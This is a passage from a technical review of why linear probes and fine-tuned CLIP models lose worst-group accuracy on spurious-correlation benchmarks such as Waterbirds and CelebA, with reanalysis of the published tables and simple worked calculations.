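To check the mechanism, Holstege and colleagues measured the variance of the embeddings along each classifier's direction w, which is wᵀΣw / wᵀw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. This variance was high for ordinary probes and much lower for probes fitted after whitening.

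Standardisation doesn't fit this explanation well. It rescales each coordinate but leaves the correlations between them, and it also moved the probes towards lower-variance directions. Yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23.6 points lower than whitening's, so it must have lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing. Avoiding high-variance directions is evidently not enough to improve accuracy on rare groups. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that high-variance features aren't always spurious, and give MultiNLI as a likely exception.

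None of these experiments used CLIP. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. Both encoders were fine-tuned on the same skewed images later used to train the probe. That fine-tuning may have made background and gender more prominent in the embeddings, so the results could differ for frozen CLIP embeddings.

For CLIP on CelebA, whitening should make little difference to a fully trained probe, because the weight penalty in the main comparison was tiny and a linear classifier almost certainly can't fit every label. Whitening could matter more on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, where training may have stopped before the probe learned the low-variance directions.

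Whitening also does not address other causes, for which Holstege and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Nagarajan and colleagues. That paper distinguishes two kinds of skew in data where the core feature alone could classify every training example. Geometric skew means that fitting a few exceptions takes a shorter weight vector than fitting the whole dataset, so a max-margin classifier can use the spurious feature for most examples and fit the exceptions separately. With statistical skew, gradient descent gives the spurious feature weight early in training and can take very long to remove that weight, even when the max-margin classifier would not use the feature.

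A small calculation illustrates statistical skew. Suppose that two features each equal +1 or −1, and that the core feature always matches the class while the spurious one matches it 95% of the time. If the weights start at zero, the first training step gives the spurious feature 90% as much weight as the core feature.

### Background directions in CLIP embeddings

A linear probe can use the background only if the embedding represents it in a linearly readable form. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested a simple case of this, in which an image's embedding is approximately the sum of an object embedding and a background embedding. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds and, for 300,000 composites, computed the cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. The average similarity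 was 0.81 to 0.82 for two CLIP vision transformers, 0.90 to 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, and 0.72 to 0.75 for transformers trained to classify ImageNet.

These scores probably overstate how well object and background embeddings add up, because CLIP's image embeddings all point in roughly similar directions. If the embeddings of any two unrelated images had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the sum of two would have a cosine similarity of 0.58 with a third. A comparison with mismatched objects and backgrounds would show how much of the score comes from this general similarity.

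Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, find directions without pasted images. They extract the main directions of variation, rotate them so that each image depends strongly on only a few, and label each one with the text descriptions that match it best. Removing the directions that represented backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy on a spurious-correlation benchmark by 22.6%. The method forces all directions to be at right angles to each other, so if bird type and background are not at right angles in CLIP, removing one may also remove part of the other.

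The zero-shot weights contain such directions too. Dai and Joshi compared prompts with photographs that didn't show the named animal. "A photo of a camel" was more similar to empty deserts than to empty pastures, while "a photo of a cow" was more similar to the pastures. The prompts don't mention scenery, so CLIP's text encoder must have added that information.

Ishizaki, Yamagami and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Calibration Approach to Knowledge-free Group Robust Classification*, changed the class prompts' embeddings but not the image embeddings. They collected words related to the training images, clustered the words' embeddings, and removed the directions of the nearest cluster from the class embeddings. With ViT-L/14, the best version raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 44.2% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 85.1% on CelebA.

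The gains suggest that zero-shot CLIP's weights have a harmful component on both benchmarks, and a larger one on Waterbirds. This is less certain because the cluster nearest to the class embeddings could contain words about the class itself, and because changing the prompt embeddings also moves the threshold. The numbers of words and clusters also differed between the two datasets, so tuning may account for some of the gain. The linear probe results in the same comparison match Zhang and Ré's exactly, so they add no evidence about probes.

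### Which concepts do the trained weights resemble?

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, come closest to a direct measurement. They start a linear probe on CLIP ViT-L/14 from the embeddings of the class names, train it with equal weight for each class, and compare the trained weights with the text embeddings of concepts. The concepts come from captions of the training images, and a language model helps filter out any that relate to the classes. With two classes, the score of a concept with text embedding t for class k is

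(w_k − w_other) · t

whenever that is positive. A high score means that the concept pushes the prediction towards class k.

On Waterbirds, the top concepts for landbirds included "forest", "bamboo" and "grass", and those for waterbirds included "water", "lake" and "boat". On CelebA, "man", "actor" and "hat" scored high for "non-blonde hair", and no concept passed the cut-off for "blonde hair". Păduraru and colleagues take the empty list to mean that feminine features don't affect the prediction. But if "man" lowers the score for "blonde" and "woman" leaves it unchanged, the probe's prediction still depends on gender.

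A high score after training doesn't show that training increased it, because the embedding of "waterbird" was probably already close to that of "lake". Computing the scores for the starting weights would provide a baseline. Even then, a text embedding may poorly represent how the same concept appears in image embeddings.

In a second experiment, Păduraru and colleagues tested whether these concepts affect accuracy. They removed from the training data the groups that contradict the correlation, then added a penalty that made both classes' weights equally similar to each listed concept.

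| Probe trained without the minority groups | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty on random unrelated concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Penalty on the listed concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% |

On Waterbirds, the listed concepts helped 11.3 points more than random ones, which is good evidence that the probe had been using those background directions. On CelebA, the penalty made almost no difference. Perhaps words such as "man" and "actor" don't capture the direction that separates men from women in the image embeddings.

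Păduraru and colleagues suspect that such associations come more from the probe's training data than from CLIP itself, though they say separating the two is an open problem. Part of their evidence is that a CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet recognised all of 1,000 generated pictures of peafowl, but when the pictures also included firemen, it recognised only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet without CLIP, also fell, from 100% to 30.1%. Running zero-shot CLIP on the same pictures would show how much of the association was there before the ImageNet training.

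### Removing the background from both classifiers

On Waterbirds, Dai and Joshi removed the direction of the exact photograph behind each bird, for both zero-shot CLIP and an ordinary linear probe. A classifier that relies more on the background should gain more worst-group accuracy from this. The table lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Waterbirds | Zero-shot, ViT | Probe, ViT | Zero-shot, ResNet | Probe, ResNet |
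|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 35.67 / 90.41 | 72.27 / 97.83 | 36.14 / 92.89 | 61.37 / 96.62 |
| Background removed | 55.45 / 87.55 | 88.16 / 96.71 | 75.23 / 87.65 | 79.28 / 93.83 |
| Change, worst group | +19.8 | +15.9 | +39.1 | +17.9 |

Removing the background raised worst-group accuracy by more percentage points for the zero-shot classifier than for the probe with both encoders. But the probe had fewer errors to correct, so the share of errors removed is also relevant. With the ViT, removing the background eliminated 57% of the probe's worst-group errors and 31% of the zero-shot classifier's. With the ResNet, it eliminated 46% of the probe's and 61% of the zero-shot classifier's. The two measures agree only for the ResNet, where zero-shot CLIP appears to depend more on the background than the probe does.

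These probes also raise more doubt about the 7.9% that Zhang and Ré reported for ResNet-50. The tables list the encoder only as "CLIP ResNet", but if it is ResNet-50, then a probe on the same encoder scored 25 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on the worst group after one epoch of training.

On CelebA, Dai and Joshi removed the embedding of a photograph of a bald celebrity, hoping to remove everything except hair. They report results for the probe but not for zero-shot CLIP.

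| Removed from the CelebA embedding | Probe, ViT | Probe, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.22 / 94.78 | 38.89 / 95.29 |
| Text of random characters | 61.67 / 93.95 | 50.56 / 94.99 |
| Bald celebrity of the opposite gender | 66.67 / 85.45 | 66.11 / 87.98 |
| Bald celebrity of the same gender | 83.88 / 87.60 | 83.33 / 87.76 |

Removing the embedding of a meaningless string raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 14 points, so not all of the gain comes from removing gender. Removing the string's embedding probably helps by shifting the threshold. If b is the removed vector, scaled to length 1, an image's score changes by −(u · b)(w · b). When all images are about equally similar to b, this change is nearly the same for every image, so it acts like an intercept.

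The last two rows give better evidence about gender. Both involve a bald celebrity and have similar average accuracies, but matching the gender raises worst-group accuracy by 17 points with either encoder. The probe's scores for blond men therefore seem to depend on features they share with other men. However, the test chooses the photograph by each person's true gender, so it can also act as a separate threshold for each gender.

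### Making the correlation stronger

Zaazou and Thomas varied the training data instead. They trained probes on images in which the background matched the class 95% or 100% of the time, then tested them on equal numbers of images from each of the four groups. One task was Waterbirds, and the other was to tell women from men in composite photographs. The training images for the second task mostly placed women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The encoders were a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data and a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. The table again lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

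| Task and encoder | Zero-shot | Probe, 95% match | Probe, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 51.3 / 74.5 | 61.6 / 79.8 | 24.5 / 62.4 |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 50.9 / 72.4 | 67.4 / 83.6 | 21.9 / 63.2 |
| Gender, CLIP | 48.3 / 71.4 | 23.4 / 57.3 | 5.3 / 49.6 |
| Gender, SigLIP 2 | 64.2 / 71.3 | 32.3 / 58.9 | 9.3 / 51.4 |

At a 95% match, the probe beat zero-shot classification on Waterbirds with both encoders. On the gender task, it lost 24.9 points on the worst group with CLIP and 31.9 with SigLIP 2, so the drop also occurs with encoders newer than OpenAI's original CLIP models. Average accuracy, which weights all groups equally in this test, also fell, so gains on the other groups did not make up for the loss.

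At a 100% match, the gender probes scored almost exactly the 50% average and 0% worst-group accuracy that a classifier using only the background would get. A classifier that always answered "man" would get the same scores. But if the class shares stayed about the same between the two columns, only the link between class and background changed, so increased reliance on the background best explains the further decline.

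The two-feature example also predicts the difference between the tasks. With CLIP, a probe trained on balanced groups averaged 93.4% on Waterbirds but only 74.2% on the gender task, so gender is much harder to read from these embeddings than bird type. If we take those averages as the accuracy of the core feature alone, the formula predicts minority accuracies of about 70% on Waterbirds and about 5% on the gender task at a 95% match. The measured worst-group accuracies were 61.6% and 23.4%. The predictions are rough because the formula assumes equal classes and a perfectly readable background, but they correctly place Waterbirds far above the gender task.

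## What happens when the whole encoder is fine-tuned, or the two classifiers are mixed?

Training CLIP's last layer along with the classifier does not prevent the drop in worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Results for fine-tuning the whole encoder come from other datasets, where ordinary fine-tuning can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, mixing the probe with the zero-shot classifier gives higher worst-group accuracy than either one alone, though a better threshold for the zero-shot classifier might have achieved the same.

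### Training only the last layer

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as fine-tuning CLIP, but the method freezes both encoders and trains only the projection layers, which turn the encoders' internal features into embeddings. A study by You and colleagues does the same, and its appendix compares zero-shot CLIP with its ERM baseline. Both studies use ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14@336px, a version of ViT-L/14 trained further on larger images, and keep the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

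The table lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays classed as illness or no illness, with groups that also depend on the patient's race and gender.

| Study and benchmark | Zero-shot, ResNet-50 | ERM, ResNet-50 | Zero-shot, ViT | ERM, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, CelebA | 65.8 / 80.7 | 52.8 / 93.9 | 70.6 / 85.0 | 23.3 / 94.3 |
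| You and colleagues, Waterbirds | 44.9 / 90.8 | 45.6 / 94.1 | 54.4 / 93.5 | 57.9 / 97.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, Waterbirds | 44.9 / 90.8 | 54.4 / 93.5 | 34.0 / 88.5 | 58.1 / 96.8 |
| You and colleagues, MetaShift | 79.5 / 91.7 | 73.9 / 90.1 | 89.3 / 97.1 | 89.2 / 97.4 |
| You and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.0 / 80.4 | 18.5 / 90.0 | 0.0 / 90.0 | 14.1 / 90.5 |

Worst-group accuracy falls clearly below zero-shot only on CelebA, by 13.0 points with ResNet-50 and 47.2 with the ViT. The ViT's drop corresponds to a fall from 127 to 42 correctly classified images among the 180 of blond men. On MetaShift, the ResNet-50 drop is about four photographs in a group of 65, and there is no real change with the ViT.

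The gains on CheXpert are not very informative because the zero-shot classifier barely worked. Always answering "illness" would be correct for 90.5% of the test images, slightly more than the zero-shot ViT got right. On Waterbirds, the two studies report nearly the same result for the trained ViT (57.9% and 58.1%), but their zero-shot results for the same encoder differ by 20 points. The gain from training is therefore either 3.5 or 24.1 points, depending on the zero-shot baseline.

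Yang and colleagues left out CelebA because zero-shot CLIP was not less accurate on blond men. That choice makes sense if the aim is to repair faults in pretrained CLIP, but it excludes the benchmark on which training lowers worst-group accuracy the most.

For the ViT, it makes sense that the results resemble a probe's. Its projection layer is a matrix P that multiplies a vector h of 1,024 internal features. With two classes, the decision depends on the sign of

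d · Ph = (Pᵀd) · h

where d is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. However training changes P and d, the boundary stays flat in the space of h. The ERM baseline is in effect another linear classifier, fitted one layer further down.

The loss can matter more than which layers are trained. Yang and colleagues also trained the projection layers on Waterbirds with CLIP's original contrastive loss, pairing each image with captions that contain its class name. With the ViT, this gave 89.7% worst-group accuracy and 97.2% average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 31.6 points higher than with ERM, and average accuracy was no lower. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy reached 77.1%, but average accuracy fell to 81.3%. Neither contrastive training nor ERM used group labels except to choose settings and the stopping point. The two methods differed in their targets and had separately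 tuned learning rates, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gain.

Ordinary training (ERM) can also correct a spurious correlation that CLIP has already learned. In ImageNet, pictures of baby pacifiers often include a baby, and zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 did badly on those without one. When Yang and colleagues trained the model with ERM to tell pacifiers from water bottles, worst-group accuracy rose from 30.8% to 96.2%. These figures match 8 and 25 correct out of 26 images, so the group is small, but the gain is far larger than sampling error would explain.

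### Training the whole encoder

The only evidence from Yang and colleagues about training whole encoders is a remark that freezing them gave better average and worst-group accuracy in preliminary experiments. They give no figures.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fine-tuning the whole image encoder on FMoW, a satellite benchmark whose groups are regions of the world. With CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy in the worst region from 18.7% zero-shot to 40.2%. Accuracy on test images like those in training rose more, from 20.4% to 68.6%, so the gap between the two widened from 1.7 to 28.4 points.

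That gap overstates the differences between regions. The worst-region figure comes from the benchmark's shifted test set, whose images date from a different period than the training images, while the other figure comes from the unshifted set. The gain in the worst region is also unsurprising, because zero-shot CLIP classified fewer than one in five images there correctly, which left little accuracy to lose in training.

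*StarFT* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and then tests it zero-shot on Waterbirds, without training on that dataset. During fine-tuning, it aligns the model's predictions with the original CLIP's on prompts that mention spurious features. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 49.9 points, compared with 61.2 for the original model. Full fine-tuning with this safeguard therefore need not make zero-shot CLIP rely more on backgrounds. The training data did not contain the Waterbirds correlation, so the test does not show what ERM would do with it.

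### How fine-tuning can distort features

Most research on the harm from fine-tuning CLIP uses a different test, in which a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing in this setting. According to Zhang and Ré's summary, fine-tuning was more accurate on data like the training data but could be less accurate than probing on shifted data.

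A classifier with two linear layers shows how this can happen. Let B be the encoder, v the weights of the classifier on top of it, and v · Bx the score of an image x. Suppose the correct score is 1, and let e be the amount by which the current score falls short. A gradient step then changes the two layers by amounts proportional to

- e · Bx for the classifier v
- e · v xᵀ for the encoder B

The second change affects only images that are not orthogonal to x. If an image z is orthogonal to x and absent from training, its embedding Bz stays fixed, while the classifier applied to both images changes.

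Take x and z of length 1, and suppose that the pretrained encoder gives both the embedding (1, 0). The classifier starts at (0, 1), so both images score 0, although both should score 1. Training uses only x, with squared error and small steps:

| | Embedding of x | Embedding of z | Classifier | Score of x | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
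| Both layers trained | (1.10, 0.46) | (1, 0) | (0.46, 1.10) | 1 | 0.46 |

With a frozen encoder, what the classifier learns about x carries over to z. When both layers train, the embedding of x and the classifier move towards each other, but the embedding of z stays where it was and no longer fits the classifier.

The damage depends on where v starts. If it starts at (1, 1), the weights the probe found, the error is already zero, so training doesn't change the encoder. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning everything from those weights.

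Feature distortion does not explain the CelebA drop, mainly because a linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and so can't distort its features. Distortion also affects kinds of images that training never covers, whereas CelebA's training set contains 1,387 blond men. They are rare, but their gradients do reach the encoder during fine-tuning. The probe fails on CelebA even though it is the safer choice in tests between datasets.

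### Limiting the changes with a sparse autoencoder

Morelli and colleagues measured this kind of drift and proposed SAE-FT to limit it. SAE-FT uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features match recognisable concepts, such as "ladder". They train the autoencoder on the original CLIP's embeddings and then freeze it.

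Fine-tuning then minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus two penalties. Let Δr be the change in an image's embedding, Δs the change in its dictionary features, and D the matrix that turns features back into an embedding. The first penalty is

‖Δr − DΔs‖²

which is the part of the change that the dictionary can't express. The second penalises any feature that is active after fine-tuning but was inactive for the same image before. Existing features may become stronger or weaker without charge.

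The table compares several ways of fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Similarity to the original embeddings is measured by centred kernel alignment, where 1 means the two sets of embeddings have the same geometry up to rotation and scale. The last column gives the average accuracy over four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

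| Model | Similarity to original | Original features kept | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on ‖Δr‖² | 1.00 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the embeddings so much that the original SAE dictionary no longer describes them. Limiting the change raises accuracy under distribution shift by more than 5 points, but using the dictionary to do so adds almost nothing. SAE-FT beats a plain penalty on the size of the change by 0.1 points, which is within its variation between runs, and Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal. In the worst region of FMoW, both methods reach 42.8%, 2.6 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

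Nothing in SAE-FT specifically prevents the failure on blond men either. Its two penalties restrict how the encoder changes its features, but the classifier can still give "man" a large negative weight when predicting "blond". A linear probe changes no embeddings, so both penalties are zero, yet the CelebA drop occurs.

### Mixing the probe with the zero-shot classifier

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, acts on the classifier as well. It replaces each weight with

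(1 − α) × zero-shot weight + α × trained weight

so α = 0 is the original model and α = 1 the trained one. For a whole network, averaging the weights is different from averaging the outputs. For linear classifiers on the same input, it comes to the same thing, since the mixed score is the weighted average of the two scores:

s_α = (1 − α) s_zero-shot + α s_probe

The coefficient isn't the probe's share of the influence, because whichever classifier has longer weights also has larger scores.

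Zhang and Ré tested the linear version, trying α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the value with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The last two columns of the table give the mixture's advantage in points of worst-group accuracy.

| Encoder and benchmark | Mixture, worst group / average | Over zero-shot | Over the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 85.6 / 88.6 | +11.6 | +73.7 |
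| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 80.0 / 87.4 | +17.9 | +51.7 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 49.8 / 91.0 | 0 | +41.9 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 65.9 / 97.6 | +40.2 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10.02 | 58.2 / 79.1 | +19.1 | +6.9 |
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR-10.02 | 87.5 / 97.0 | +15.5 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10.001 | 53.3 / 81.1 | +21.9 | +9.3 |
| ResNet-50, Nonliving-26 | 36.7 / 83.6 | +30.7 | +4.7 |

The zero for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is based on the zero-shot figure of 49.8% in the preprint's appendix, not the 36.6% in its main table. On Living-17, FMoW and the two text benchmarks, the mixture scores the same as the probe.

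On CelebA, the mixture has higher worst-group accuracy than either the zero-shot classifier or the probe, with both encoders. With two classes, a mixture can't change an answer on which both classifiers agree, because the average of two positive scores is positive and the average of two negative scores is negative. All its gains must come from images on which they disagree. CelebA has many of these because the zero-shot classifier labels too many people blond and the probe labels too few. When one classifier is wrong by a small margin and the other is right by a large one, the mixture is right.

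On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the two classifiers' errors overlap too much for mixing to work. The probe recognised only 7.9% of waterbirds on land, apparently its worst group, so no mixture could raise the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on that group by more than 7.9 points.

On CIFAR-10.02 with ResNet-50, the mixture's average accuracy is also higher than either classifier's, which is another sign that their errors can cancel. On CelebA, the mixture's average accuracy is 6 to 7 points below the probe's, so its gains on blond men come with many more errors on other people.

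### Could a shifted threshold do the same?

Mixing a classifier that predicts a class too often with one that predicts it too rarely also produces a threshold between the two. The gain on CelebA might therefore come from the change in threshold alone. Zhang and Ré didn't test this, and their comparison favours the mixture, because they chose its α using validation data with group labels but didn't adjust the zero-shot classifier's threshold from the one set by the prompts.

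If each group's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, we can roughly estimate the effect of raising the threshold for predicting blond. With ResNet-50, the zero-shot classifier's worst group, at 74.0%, was probably one of the non-blond groups. Increasing that group's accuracy to 85.6% requires raising the threshold by 0.42 standard deviations. This lowers accuracy in both blond groups, so they must have started at 93% or more to end at 85.6% or more. Average accuracy would then be about 89%, close to the mixture's 88.6%.

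A shifted threshold could therefore explain the whole gain if zero-shot CLIP originally recognised at least 93% of both blond men and blond women. Nobody has published either figure for these prompts. The mixture's result suggests that the figure for blond men was at least about 86%, unless the few blond men the probe recognised were ones that zero-shot CLIP missed. A figure between 86% and 93% would mean that the threshold alone was not enough. With ViT-L/14, by the same calculation, the starting accuracy would have to be about 94% for a shifted threshold to match both the mixture's worst-group and average accuracy.

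Moving the probe's threshold almost certainly could not have produced the mixture's gain. Raising accuracy on blond men from 11.9% to 85.6% means lowering the threshold by 2.2 standard deviations. For the non-blond groups to stay above 85.6% after that, the original probe would need to have made fewer than ten errors on all 17,302 non-blond test images, and it would have missed about 890 blond women. Lowering such a probe's threshold by one standard deviation would correct more than 500 images overall, so training for average loss would not have left the threshold there. The mixture must have gained something from the zero-shot classifier's direction, along which blond men score more like blond women than they do along the probe's.

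For Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues published the zero-shot accuracy of all four groups, which makes the calculation less speculative:

| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14@336px |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

The ViT misses many waterbirds even on water, so its threshold for "waterbird" is too high. Under the same assumptions, the best threshold would raise its worst-group accuracy from 34% to about 67% and its average from 88.5% to about 91%. That worst-group accuracy is 9 points higher than ERM achieved by training the projection layers. ResNet-50 instead gets most birds right on their usual background and about half wrong on the other, so the best threshold would raise its worst-group accuracy only from 45% to about 52%.
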